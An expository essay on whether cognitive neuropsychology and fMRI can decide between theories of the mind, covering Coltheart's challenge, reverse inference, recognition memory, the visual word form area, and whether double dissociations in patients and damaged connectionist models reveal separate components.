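Coltheart answered Patterson and Plaut in *Lessons From Cognitive Neuropsychology for Cognitive Science* (2010). He accepted that the field might have revealed very little about how the brain works, but said this was "not important" because the field's main aim was to discover the functional architecture of the mind. He supported this with quotations from leading researchers and an analysis of what the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* had published. He thought his critics had called the field a failure without considering its aim.

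The two critics accepted his description of the field but replied that researchers now knew enough about the brain to make ignoring it unwise, and that doing so kept cognitive neuropsychology isolated. They cited Shallice, who wrote in 1988 that the location of an injury was not vital, mainly because reliable information was so hard to get, but that this might change. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut recall that the critics concluded that "the situation has changed".

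Coltheart's answer addresses the complaint that the field neglected the brain, but not the complaint about diagrams. How a component represents and processes information is a question about the mind, so researchers who care only about the mind still need to answer it. Coltheart doesn't object to computational models, since he and his colleagues built a computational model of the two-route theory of reading.

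The naming study also bears on his own aim, because whether the patients had one deficit or two is a question about functional architecture. Evidence about the brain suggested an answer that their test scores alone had not. Lambon Ralph cites Plaut's model of optic aphasia, a difficulty in naming objects by sight, which supports a similar point. Plaut reasoned that a brain in which every neuron connected to every other would not fit in the skull, so he made the model favour short connections. The effects of damage then depended on its location as well as its extent.

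### Whether a model can be made to fit anything

Harley's point about flexible models would weaken all of this if it were right. A modeller who can change the representations, the training and the type of damage may be able to reproduce any set of results. If so, reproducing them proves little. Lambon Ralph replies that anyone who has struggled to train a model knows this is false. He adds that critics also fault models for failing to capture every finding, sometimes in the same review. He also argues that the changes needed to make a model work can be informative.

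The struggle to train a model shows that a particular design can fail, but modellers might never run out of new designs. Theorists who draw diagrams are just as free to add boxes. In *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, Goldberg compared adding a module for every observation to inventing "a separate deity for every thing". But with a running model, other researchers can at least check whether the added part produces the errors it is meant to explain.

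In 1997, Gary Dell and colleagues published a model of naming errors that predicted some patients' responses poorly. Most of these patients often gave no answer. The researchers then restricted the model to patients who mainly produced wrong words or nonwords, and the fit improved. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut consider this legitimate because it made the theory's limits public, but it also left the model unable to explain why some patients say nothing.

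## What brain imaging added to theories of cognition

Two computer models can produce the same errors in different ways, and the brain may produce them in a third way. In the 1990s psychologists gained another source of evidence when they became able to scan healthy people's brains during a task. Their main tool has been functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Critics accept that imaging can show roughly where in the brain a process happens, but they doubt that it has ever given anyone a reason to prefer one theory of cognition to another.

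### Brain activity as one more measurement

The Cambridge neuroscientist Richard Henson made the case for imaging in *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* (2005). He argued that a scan provides another dependent variable, something else to measure when an experimenter changes the task. Psychologists already measured the speed and accuracy of responses, but a response comes at the end of several processes and may hide the differences between them. For example, someone deciding whether a word was on an earlier list may draw on several kinds of information but can answer only "yes" or "no".

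Brain imaging can help test theories of cognition only if what it measures is connected to what those theories describe. Henson therefore assumed a systematic mapping from psychological function to brain structure. In the weak form of this assumption, a process uses the same parts of the brain in every condition of an experiment. In the strong form, every process has its own set of regions, and those regions do nothing else.

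He needs only the weak form for what he later named forward inference. Suppose one theory holds that two tasks use different processes, and a rival theory holds that they use the same process to different degrees. If the tasks produce patterns of activity that differ in kind, the result supports the first theory, even if the experimenter doesn't know what any of the regions does. The reasoning resembles that of a double dissociation, with two brain regions in place of two patients.

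A difference in kind is hard to establish. Henson (2006) explained in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* that the change of task must affect two regions in reliably different ways. It is not enough for one region to pass the statistical threshold in the first task and another in the second, because a region that misses the threshold may still have been active. Even a reliable difference could reflect a single process that excites one region and inhibits the other, so he also required activity in both regions to change in the same direction from a baseline in at least one of the tasks. He acknowledged that few imaging studies had reported the tests needed to meet these criteria.

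### Working back from an active region

Many imaging researchers see activity in a region, recall that earlier studies found activity there during some mental process, and conclude that the process was taking place. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack called this reverse inference and thought it had become an epidemic. One of his examples is a study of mother rats, which found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when the rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

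The conclusion doesn't follow, because the striatum might have been active for some other reason. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a region is active when the process is absent. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' theorem to estimate this for Broca's area and language. If *L* means that a task engages language and *A* means that the region is active, then:

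P(*L* | *A*) = P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) / [P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) + P(*A* | not *L*) P(not *L*)]

P(*L*) is how likely it seemed before the scan that the task engaged language. For the other quantities, Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). If language had seemed as likely as not to be involved, the calculation is:

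(0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

Activity in Broca's area therefore raises the probability from 50% to 69%, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. A starting probability of 20% would rise only to 36%. Smaller regions are more informative. Poldrack used a cube 20 millimetres wide, but a 4-millimetre cube at the same spot would raise the probability from 50% to 82%.

A lack of activity is even less informative. On the same figures, finding Broca's area inactive would lower the probability that a task involves language only from 50% to 47%, because four out of five language comparisons hadn't activated it either. These numbers are rough, since the database sorted experiments into categories as broad as "language". But they suggest that a scan that didn't find the expected activity would be weak evidence against the theory that a task involves language.

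Poldrack didn't want researchers to abandon reverse inference. Two years earlier, he and Anthony Wagner had recommended it in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* Their example was that the sounds and the meanings of words consistently activate different parts of the prefrontal cortex. He also pointed out that inferences from behaviour have the same weakness. A patient's errors of meaning are good evidence of damage to knowledge of meaning only if other kinds of damage rarely cause such errors.

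### Coltheart's challenge

Coltheart (2006), in *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, claimed that no imaging study had yet helped psychologists choose between two cognitive theories, and challenged readers to name one that had. They had to state two theories in purely psychological terms, show that one predicted a certain pattern of brain activity while the other predicted its absence, and name a study that had found which prediction was right. The study only had to make one theory more likely, not prove it. For the sake of argument, Coltheart assumed some systematic mapping from function to structure and set aside his earlier claim that facts about the brain could never bear on such theories.

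Several researchers replied in the same issue of the journal *Cortex*. The psychologist Carlo Umiltà offered two competing theories of attention. People can direct attention on purpose, or something like a sudden flash can capture it, and psychologists disagree about whether one cognitive system controls both. Umiltà argued that scans supported two systems, because the two kinds of attention involve different brain networks. Coltheart answered that nothing in Umiltà's paper would change if he had written "brain system" instead of "cognitive system", so these were theories about the brain rather than cognition.

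The philosopher Adina Roskies compared this to complaining that a statement about whales is really about octopuses because changing the word would make it so. In *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, Roskies (2009) argued that nobody could meet Coltheart's challenge as he had framed it. A purely psychological theory doesn't mention places in the brain, so it can't predict a pattern of brain activity without an assumption connecting the two. She assumed that activity in different regions is evidence, though not proof, of different functions. Anyone who accepts that functions map systematically onto brain regions should accept this assumption, which makes Umiltà's result a reason to prefer a theory with two systems.

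Roskies is right that Coltheart couldn't accept the mapping and then refuse every inference that depends on it. But her answer relies heavily on this assumption. She admits that two brain circuits in different places might carry out the same operation, though she considers this unlikely. Her other example is a study that found separate brain systems for remembering words and remembering locations over a few seconds. Coltheart replied that no psychologist had claimed that one cognitive system did both. This is a fair complaint, because it means the study didn't settle an existing disagreement. Strikingly, Roskies also supports the mapping partly with dissociations in patients.

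In *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (2006), the psychologist Mike Page took Coltheart's side and argued that imaging had contributed so little because cognitive theories often make no prediction about brain activity. In the two-route theory of reading, for example, both routes start from the same letters and end in the same speech sounds, so they might lie side by side in the brain or even intermingle. The theory also assumes that both routes work on every printed word. A scan in which YACHT and SHUP activated the same region wouldn't contradict the theory, so a scan in which they activated different regions wouldn't support it. Coltheart accepted this reasoning, although he had the most to gain from such a scan.

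Page also thought that forward inference would find too many functions. High and low musical notes activate different parts of the auditory cortex, but few psychologists would conclude that people use different processes to hear them. Henson answered that detecting a high note and detecting a low one are different functions. If so, they differ by definition and the scan adds nothing. Any two things that a person can tell apart must affect the brain differently, so better scanners would keep revealing new "functions".

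A region may also be active without contributing to the task. Page cites work by Nikos Logothetis and colleagues, who recorded from neurons during fMRI and found that the signal mainly reflects the input to a region and the processing within it, not its output. A region might therefore look active while other parts of the brain are suppressing it.

To show how little the location of a process matters to a cognitive theory, Page imagines a colleague who sends him a list of the stages in producing a word, each matched to a brain area. The next day the colleague apologises because the columns were misaligned, and sends a corrected list. Page says his understanding of how people produce words would be the same on both days.

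This argument is persuasive about theories that leave out location, but theorists can choose to include it. The model of naming in semantic dementia included it, and swapping left and right would have made the model wrong. Page expects that any theory detailed enough to predict a scan will also make different predictions about behaviour, which would be cheaper to test. He may often be right, but this is a forecast about future theories and doesn't show that scans could never help.

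### Remembering and merely knowing

Henson's main example came from recognition memory. People study a list of words and later try to pick them out from new ones. For each word they recognise, they say whether they "remember" it, perhaps recalling what came just before it on the list, or merely "know" that it was there.

Some psychologists think "remember" and "know" answers draw on two kinds of memory, recollection of an event and a feeling of familiarity. Others think memories differ only in strength, and that people answer "remember" when a memory is stronger than the higher of two thresholds and "know" when it falls between them. Behavioural experiments had found ways to affect one answer without the other, which seemed to favour two kinds of memory, but a model with a single scale of strength and two thresholds could also reproduce these results.

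Henson and his colleagues scanned people during this task in a study published in 1999. The posterior cingulate, towards the back of the brain, was more active when people answered "remember", while a region in the right frontal lobe was more active when they answered "know". Memories that differed only in strength should have produced different amounts of the same activity, so Henson later presented the opposite responses of the two regions as evidence for two kinds of memory.

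The frontal activity had another possible explanation. People who find a word familiar but can't recall seeing it may check more carefully before they answer. Henson and his colleagues tested this in a second study by asking people to judge whether each word was old or new and say how confident they were. If activity in the frontal region depended on the strength of a memory, it should have changed steadily from confident "new" answers to confident "old" ones. Instead it was greatest when people were unsure, whichever answer they gave. Together, the two studies fitted a theory with only one kind of memory, plus a process that checks words whose strength is close to the threshold.

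Coltheart cited this reinterpretation as a reason to reject the example. Henson (2006), in *What Has (Neuro)psychology Told Us About the Mind (So Far)?*, replied that the reinterpretation was a new theory, since the original single-process theory had no separate checking process. He thought the proper response was to design more experiments, and he listed several that had tried to separate memory from checking. In these, activity in the perirhinal cortex, part of the temporal lobe, fell for familiar words, apparently regardless of how confident participants were. Recollection was associated with activity in the hippocampus and parts of the parietal lobe. Henson concluded that the evidence still favoured two kinds of memory.

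Page thought the later results had weakened the argument. The first study was impressive because one region responded more to "remember" and the other more to "know". If the new familiarity signal was the same for both answers, as Page took it to be, the regions no longer showed opposite patterns. One region might respond to any memory above the lower threshold and another only to memories above the higher one, which would require only a single scale of memory strength.

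He also found that the two sides disagreed about less than the researchers using brain scans seemed to assume. Wayne Donaldson, a leading single-process theorist, had written that it "would be silly" to deny that people sometimes recollect details. Donaldson claimed that the answers "remember" and "know" don't capture the difference between recollecting and not recollecting. Finding signs of recollection in a scan therefore can't refute him. Researchers would have to show that recollection determined which answer people gave.

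The study of confidence was the cleanest test in this sequence because its two hypotheses predicted clearly different results. But it tested what a region of the brain does, and both theories of memory could still explain the results, one of them with an added process. By 2006 imaging had contributed to the study of memory by leading researchers to consider checking and to control for it in later experiments, but it had not produced the decision between theories that Coltheart asked for.

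### Holding behaviour to the same standard

Henson also questioned whether behavioural evidence would pass Coltheart's test. Coltheart had named two disputes that he thought such evidence had settled, including whether readers convert all the letters of a word into sounds at once or work partly from left to right. How long people take to read an irregular word aloud depends on where the irregular spelling comes, which suggests that they work from left to right. But Marco Zorzi had reproduced this result with a model that converts all the letters at once. The result in his model depended mainly on how consistently a spelling maps onto a sound, which tends to vary with the spelling's position.

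A briefly flashed word can also speed up reading of the next word, depending on where the sounds of the two words match. Coltheart took this as further evidence that readers convert letters into sounds from left to right. Henson suggested that the effect arises after this conversion, when people prepare to speak. If so, it should also appear when people name pictures. In Coltheart's other dispute, about whether people need the meaning of an irregular word to read it aloud, Henson thought the evidence from patients favoured the opposite side.

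More broadly, Henson thinks theories compete a little like species, in that no single experiment eliminates one and those with the most support tend to survive. This is a sensible description of psychology, but it doesn't fully answer Coltheart, who had asked only for evidence that favoured one theory over another. Henson conceded that Coltheart had since sent him more evidence on left-to-right reading, and that no data seemed to contradict the left-to-right theory. Behavioural data on reading had probably met Coltheart's standard better than brain scans on memory had.

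Page thought the balance mattered because imaging was expensive. He estimated that scanning one person for an hour cost about £1,000, roughly a hundred times what a participant in an ordinary experiment was paid. He had also heard of an American researcher who was refused funding for a behavioural study, then won it for the same study by adding scans the researcher didn't really want. One anecdote can't establish how often this happened, but it illustrates how money and talented researchers could move from an older method to a newer one without anyone having shown that the newer one was better for answering the same questions.

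### An area for written words

The argument resumed in 2013, when *Perspectives on Psychological Science* published a special section on what twenty years of fMRI had done for the understanding of cognition. As Price recounts, Coltheart now stressed that a scan had to be capable of proving a prediction of a theory false, not just be consistent with the theory. Mara Mather, John Cacioppo and Nancy Kanwisher, who introduced the section, argued that imaging could show whether a brain response was specific to one function or shared by several.

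Most diagrams of reading include a component that processes written text. Price wanted to know whether any part of the brain responds only to text, or whether readers rely on visual processes they also use for objects. In 25 years and more than 50 imaging experiments on reading, she never found an area that behaved as if it were devoted to written words.

Many researchers use the name "visual word form area" for a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back. Price and her colleagues found that this area responded more when people named pictures of objects than when they read words. High-resolution scans also showed that both tasks activated the same place. Price thinks the area helps to link what people see with sounds and meanings, which would make it useful for both words and pictures.

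Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen are among those who disagree, and they argue that the area has a unique role in reading. Laurie Glezer and colleagues reported in 2009 that it contains neurons highly selective for whole words. They used fMRI adaptation, a technique based on the fact that neurons respond less when the same thing appears again. If a second word produces a fresh response, some of the neurons must distinguish it from the first. The technique can therefore detect specialised neurons within a region that also responds to other things. The claim by Glezer's team also bears directly on a cognitive theory, since such neurons would be a plausible basis for a store of known spellings.

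The defenders can also cite evidence from patients, since damage to the area can make written words much harder to recognise than objects. Price answers that objects often have distinctive outlines, so a patient may recognise them from partial information, while words look alike and readers must take in many small features at once. When researchers measure response times as well as accuracy, these patients usually show some difficulty with objects too.

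Part of this disagreement is about the word "devoted". An area could be essential for reading even though people also use it to name pictures. Price's results are strong evidence against a patch of cortex that serves only written words, but weaker evidence against a separate reading component. She accepts that a shared area may contain neurons specialised for text, or that the specialisation may lie in how several areas communicate. Glezer's result would fit the first possibility. On Page's reasoning, neither finding could count against a two-route theory if its proponents had never said where the routes were.

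For Price, the more important lesson is that the boxes in the diagrams don't correspond one to one with regions of the brain. One region may contribute to many tasks, and several regions may contribute to what a diagram shows as a single process. This rules out Henson's strong form of the mapping and supports Poldrack's caution.

Imaging has also led her to propose processes that the diagrams omit. In a 2016 study, she and her colleagues presented eight kinds of material, including written and spoken words, invented words, pictures and humming, and had people perform two tasks with each. They found four areas with different responses within the supramarginal gyrus, a fold towards the back and side of the brain. One was most active when people read or repeated real words. The researchers suggested that it combines the stored sound of a whole word with sounds worked out from its parts. No box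 or arrow in the usual reading diagrams does this. Imaging therefore suggested a new hypothesis about cognition, but the researchers chose it because it fitted the activity, so other evidence is needed to test it.

Scans of healthy readers also affect how researchers interpret patients' impairments. Some people rely more than others on a reading pathway that includes the putamen, a structure deep in the brain. Damage to a pathway should do more harm to someone who depended on it than to someone who mostly used another, which may help explain why similar injuries can have such different effects. If everyone has the same pathways and differs only in how much they use each one, cognitive neuropsychologists can still assume that everyone shares one architecture. Even then, a patient may still be able to do a task after an injury because they had always done it in a less common way.

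### How far to trust a scan

Most of this dispute concerned what a pattern of activity means, but researchers may also disagree about what the pattern is. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and had each team test the same nine hypotheses about where activity would occur. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way.

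For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a positive result, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so the result depended heavily on which team did the analysis. The teams agreed more about the underlying activity maps than about which regions passed the threshold, and pooling the maps produced a fair degree of consensus. This supports Henson's warning against comparing lists of regions that did and didn't reach significance. It also means theorists should hesitate to give up a theory because of one team's result for one region.

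Evidence from patients can provide an independent check on brain imaging. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, reviews both kinds of evidence on whether people need language to reason. In the imaging studies, researchers first find each volunteer's language regions, for example by comparing activity during sentences with activity during strings of invented words. They then scan the same volunteer during other tasks. The language regions respond strongly to both speech and writing but little, if at all, to arithmetic or logic problems, which activate other networks.

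An inactive region is weak evidence on its own, as the figures for Broca's area suggest. Locating the regions in each person makes the test more sensitive, but evidence from patients makes the case much stronger. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with large injuries to the left hemisphere and severe problems with grammar. All three could still calculate, even when the problems had brackets, where the order of operations depends on structure much as the meaning of a sentence does. Some earlier scans had linked calculation to language regions. Even if those regions do become active during calculation, the men's results are evidence that an adult can calculate without the grammar those regions normally support.

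The men might have learned a new way to calculate after their injuries, but the healthy volunteers had no reason to do so. The scans can't rule out a small contribution from language that fMRI fails to detect, but it can hardly be essential if people with severe aphasia can reason without it. Together, the two kinds of evidence count against the theory that adults use the language system to reason, which is a theory about cognition as well as the brain. This may be the best answer so far to Coltheart's challenge, although it depends at least as much on the patients as on the scans. Whether children need language to learn to reason is a separate question, because all three of Varley's patients had grown up with language.

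## Whether a double dissociation shows two separate parts

Psychologists still rely on the logic of the double dissociation when they use brain imaging, because Henson's forward inference has the same form. A flaw in that logic would therefore affect imaging studies as well as studies of patients.

An invented example makes the logic easier to check. Suppose tasks A and B both depend on one resource, and *r* is the fraction of it that a patient has left. Task A needs only 40% of the resource for a perfect score, while task B needs all of it:

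*A* = min(1, *r*/0.4)

*B* = *r*

A patient with half the resource left (*r* = 0.5) scores 100% on A and 50% on B. There is no component that only B uses, but a researcher might conclude from these scores that the injury had damaged one.

No amount of damage can produce the reverse patient, who is better at B than at A. If *r* is at least 0.4, the score on A is 100%, so the score on B cannot be higher. If *r* is lower, the score on A is two and a half times the score on B. No two values of *r* can therefore produce a double dissociation. This is why psychologists trusted double dissociations as evidence of separate parts, and the inference would be correct for this system.

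### How one resource can still produce opposite patients

Other pairs of tasks can produce opposite patterns in two patients. Suppose task C depends on the same resource as task B, but its score is 2*r* − 0.5, kept between 0 and 100%. A patient with *r* = 0.8 scores 100% on C and 80% on B. A patient with *r* = 0.3 scores 10% on C and 30% on B. The first patient does better on C than on B, and the second does better on B than on C, although the first outscores the second on both tasks.

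A double dissociation can appear even when both tasks depend on a single resource, which psychologists call a resource artefact. Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that this can happen whenever the two tasks draw on the resource in different ways. A stricter test requires a crossover, in which each patient outscores the other on one of the tasks. A single resource cannot produce a crossover if more of it always means a better score, because each patient would need to have more of the resource than the other.

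This proof assumes that the two patients were alike before their injuries. Suppose instead that people differ in how much of the resource they need for each task. One person needs 40% of it for A and all of it for B, as before. Another has spent years practising B and rarely does A, so needs all of it for A and 40% for B. When healthy, both score 100% on both tasks. If each then loses half the resource, the first scores 100% on A and 50% on B, and the second scores 50% on A and 100% on B. This is a perfect double dissociation with only one component, and no test of accuracy before the injuries would have revealed the difference between the two people.

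Patients could share a functional architecture and still have differed before their injuries in how demanding they found tasks A and B. Lambon Ralph lists differences before the injury among the possible causes of a dissociation. They could produce a double dissociation only if some healthy people find A much more demanding than B and others find B much more demanding than A. Researchers could look for such people by timing healthy volunteers on both tasks, or by making the tasks harder until the volunteers begin to make mistakes.

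Chance can also produce patients with opposite impairments. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injury impairs performance on two tasks equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. About one patient in 44 will do at least 20 points better on the first task, and one in 44 at least 20 points better on the second. A researcher who screened 200 patients could expect four or five of each, and might publish the two most striking cases. Retesting those patients would show whether luck in the testing produced the difference, but it wouldn't rule out luck in which connections the injury destroyed.

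### Living and non-living things

These examples show what is possible in principle. Damaged networks provide a fuller test, because researchers know how they built the network and which part they damaged.

In 1984 Warrington and Shallice described four people who had recovered from herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, but were much worse at identifying living things than objects. One of them, SBY, identified none of the living things in a set of coloured pictures but 75% of the non-living ones. SBY defined a wasp as a "bird that flies" but a towel as "material used to dry people". Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy found the reverse in two people with large strokes. One of them, VER, pointed to the right picture for 86% of animal names but only 63% of object names.

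Warrington and her colleagues suggested that one group of patients might have lost knowledge of how things look, and the other knowledge of what they are for. People tell animals apart mostly by appearance and objects mostly by function, so these losses could explain the dissociation without the more obvious conclusion that the mind has one store of knowledge for living things and another for non-living things.

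*A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991) tested whether this could work. Farah and McClelland first had 42 students underline words in dictionary definitions. Half the students marked descriptions of appearance, and the other half marked descriptions of function. Descriptions of appearance outnumbered those of function by 7.7 to 1 for living things and by 1.4 to 1 for non-living things. This supported only half of Warrington's suggestion, since descriptions of function were outnumbered even for non-living things.

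They then built a network with 60 units for appearance and 20 for function, along with units for names and pictures, and trained it to match the names and pictures of ten living and ten non-living things. On average a living thing used 16.1 appearance units and 2.1 function units, while a non-living thing used 9.4 and 6.7. After destroying units at random, they counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19:

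| Units destroyed | Living things correct | Non-living things correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of appearance units | 22% | 80% |
| 99% of appearance units | 5% | 73% |
| 80% of function units | 100% | 87% |
| 99% of function units | 100% | 73% |

With the most severe damage to its appearance units, the network's scores came close to SBY's, although the two tasks were only roughly comparable. Each effect went in the same direction in four variants of the network, including one with equal numbers of appearance and function units.

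This network does have separable parts, and Farah and McClelland produced the two deficits by damaging different ones. A psychologist who inferred from the double dissociation that the network has one store for living things and another for non-living things would be right that there are two parts but wrong about what each one stores.

Researchers can also infer the wrong number of parts. McCarthy and Warrington reported a patient who had trouble with living things when he heard their names but could identify them from pictures. They suggested that the mind might have separate stores of knowledge for each category and for each way of reaching it, by word or by sight. Farah and McClelland produced a similar pattern by cutting connections between the name units and the appearance units in their model, without adding any stores.

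The demonstration depends heavily on the difference between 7.7 to 1 and 1.4 to 1. These ratios come from dictionary definitions, which contain what their writers thought worth mentioning, and that may differ from what people know about leopards and desks. But the ratios only need to be plausible, because the aim was only to show that a double dissociation between two categories doesn't require a store for each.

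### Concrete and abstract words

Patient PW, who had deep dyslexia, read 67% of concrete words correctly and 13% of abstract ones. Patient CAV read 36% of concrete words correctly and 55% of abstract ones. The two patients form a crossover because each outscored the other on one kind of word.

In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) reproduced this in a network that mapped a word's letters to its meaning and its meaning to its sound. They trained it on 20 pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as ROPE and ROLE. They represented meanings with 98 features, of which concrete words had 18.2 on average and abstract words had 4.7. The difference reflects an older idea that abstract words depend more on context, so they have fewer features that come to mind every time someone reads them.

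In the network, a direct pathway ran from the letters through ten intermediate units to the meaning units. A loop between the meaning units and ten "clean-up" units then moved an approximate meaning towards that of the nearest known word. Plaut and Shallice damaged each set of connections 50 times at each level of severity. After mild damage (severity 0.2) to the first stage of the direct pathway, the network read 53% of concrete words and 25% of abstract ones. After severe damage (severity 0.7) to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read 28% of concrete words and 43% of abstract ones. These results also cross over, so a resource artefact alone cannot explain them.

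According to Plaut and Shallice, concrete words have enough features to engage the clean-up loop strongly, so the loop can repair errors made by a damaged direct pathway. Abstract words engage the loop weakly and depend more on the direct pathway, so they can survive when the loop fails. Activity in the undamaged network partly supported this explanation. Its clean-up units switched almost fully on or off for concrete words but stayed near the middle of their range for abstract ones. However, Plaut and Shallice had also considered that abstract words might be better organised by meaning before the loop had any influence, and they found that concrete words were better organised at that stage.

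The network's advantage for concrete words was smaller than that of most people with deep dyslexia, and it did better on abstract words only after severe damage to the loop. That may help explain why CAV's pattern is so rare. It also means much of the result depends on the modellers' decision to give concrete words almost four times as many features as abstract words.

Plaut examined this dissociation further in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the result would be evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words by standard reasoning. But the network had no such modules, since every word used both the direct pathway and the loop.

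Whether Plaut's network shows a double dissociation "without modularity" depends on what "module" means. Bullinaria points out that the two opposite deficits came from damage in two different places, each of which mattered more for one kind of word. He sees the disagreement as only one of terminology and suggests that dropping the word "module" might reduce confusion. On his reading, the double dissociation in Plaut's network, like the one in Farah and McClelland's, reveals two parts whose functions do not match the two kinds of word.

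Another of Plaut's results is harder to dismiss in this way. Random damage to either pathway could sometimes produce either deficit. Two patients with opposite deficits might therefore have injuries to the same pathway and differ only in which connections they lost.

### Small networks and large ones

Plaut's network had only ten units in each of its intermediate and clean-up layers, so losing a single unit might have had a large effect. Bullinaria and Chater had studied this problem in 1995, in networks where every unit contributed to every item. They trained these networks on regular items, which followed a consistent rule, and irregular ones, which didn't. After damage, small networks often produced convincing double dissociations, as some earlier models had. Larger networks produced only a single dissociation, in which regular items survived better than irregular ones.

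Bullinaria later showed why the size of the network matters. An output unit adds up positive and negative contributions from many other units. In a network with 30 intermediate units, a single contribution was often larger than the total, because the others largely cancelled out. Removing one unit could completely change the answer to a particular item, almost as if that unit were a module for the item. In a network with 100 intermediate units, such large contributions were rare. Bullinaria concluded that avoiding the problem may take tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task strictly requires.

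Regular items survive damage better because training on one also helps the network learn the others. In Bullinaria's model of reading, extra practice on DINT made the pronunciation of TINT more accurate, while extra practice on PINT made it less accurate. Bullinaria and Chater obtained much the same result whether they removed units or connections, weakened all the connections, or added random noise to them.

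Bullinaria also found an exception, which weakens a crossover as evidence that a large system has separate parts. Frequent practice, too, protects an item from damage, so he made the irregular items more common in training. When they were about 30 times as common as the regular ones, mild damage mostly affected the regular items and severe damage mostly affected the irregular ones. The balance shifted at a different rate depending on whether he removed units or connections. He could therefore produce a true crossover in a network without separate parts by choosing the right amount of each kind of damage.

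He had to balance the conditions carefully, and he asks whether anything similar happens in real life. It might happen in language. Rare irregular words tend to become regular or die out, so the irregular words that remain tend to be common. A researcher who compares regular with irregular words may therefore also be comparing rare words with common ones.

Other kinds of system are also exceptions. In *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) found double dissociations in a simple electrical system and argued that they can arise in systems that don't divide into separable subsystems. Shallice had given the example of the visual cortex, which forms a continuous map of what a person sees. Two people with damage to different places on the map may be blind in different parts of the visual field, so each sees where the other cannot. This is a double dissociation,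 but the map has no natural boundary between one component and another.

### Damage that spreads

Even when a system has parts, an injury to one may change how the others work. Psychologists often assume that it doesn't, or at least that the other parts keep their basic function and just work less efficiently. In 1994, Farah called this the locality assumption and rejected it because the brain is highly interconnected.

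Her work with McClelland shows how the assumption can mislead. If patients like SBY had lost only their knowledge of what living things look like, they should still know what living things do, but often they don't. One patient in another study had to identify animals from descriptions such as "king of the jungle", which healthy people found easy, and got only 58% right. On its face, this is evidence for a store of knowledge about living things that covers both their appearance and their function.

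The same thing happened in Farah and McClelland's network, where the undamaged function units depended on support from the appearance units. Damage to the appearance units impaired knowledge of living things more, because living things had about eight appearance units for every function unit. The network never had a separate component for living things, but a psychologist who assumed that the damage had only local effects would conclude that it had lost one.

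Some researchers took parallel distributed-processing networks as evidence against the locality assumption. Plaut (1994), in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*, argued that they count against a strong form of modularity instead. Either objection gives researchers a reason to doubt that an impaired ability corresponds to a damaged component.

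### Whether there are components to find

Guy Van Orden and his colleagues went much further, in an argument that Henson summarises. Van Orden and Kenneth Paap set it out in 1997, and Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone extended it to double dissociations in 2001. Most psychologists treat behaviour as the result of a chain of components, each acting on the next. Van Orden and Paap thought it more likely that every part of the brain affects every other part. If so, an injury or a change of task alters the whole system, and nobody can work out what each component contributed. They argued that experiments seem to isolate components only because experimenters assume from the start that components exist.

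Henson distinguishes several claims behind the usual idea of modularity. He is willing to assume that behaviour results from component processes, and that experiments or injuries can affect these separately. He is less comfortable with the locality assumption, or with the idea that information flows in only one direction, since the brain has so many connections running both ways.

But Henson thinks complexity is a poor reason to give up looking for components. The parts of a living cell also affect each other, yet biologists began to understand cells by isolating those parts. Physicists established simple laws of motion by removing complications, for example by dropping objects in a vacuum. Henson adds that even highly interactive networks usually have some internal structure, such as groups of units for spelling, sound and meaning that researchers can damage separately. He would judge the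 assumption of components by whether psychologists who make it eventually agree on successful theories.

The comparison with cells is encouraging but incomplete, because biologists can take a component out of a cell and study it on its own, whereas psychologists see only the behaviour of whatever remains. Convergence is the test Henson proposes, and Van Orden and Paap claimed that research based on separate causes had already failed to converge. Still, their charge of circularity is too strong, because assuming that components exist doesn't guarantee finding evidence for them. In the example at the start of this section, a researcher could assume that tasks A and B had separate components, search for a patient who was better at B, and never find one.

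### What a researcher can still infer

As Davies argued, a double dissociation supports separate components only if they explain it better than the available alternatives do. The strength of that support therefore depends on how often the alternatives would produce the same result. Suppose a researcher thinks one component and two components are equally likely, and expects a search to find a convincing pair of patients 60% of the time if there are two components. If the search would also find such a pair 10% of the time with only one component, finding a pair raises the probability of two components to 86%. If a long search through hundreds of patients would find a pair 40% of the time even with only one component, the probability rises only to 60%.

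Chater similarly denies that double dissociation is a reliable general rule for discovering the structure of the mind, and wants researchers to judge each case on its merits. He adds that even a single dissociation can be informative if a theory has trouble explaining it. This follows from the example of tasks A and B, where a patient who was better at B would be enough to refute the theory of a single resource, at least if that patient had found B harder before the injury. The patient who was better at A would add nothing, since the theory already predicts such patients.

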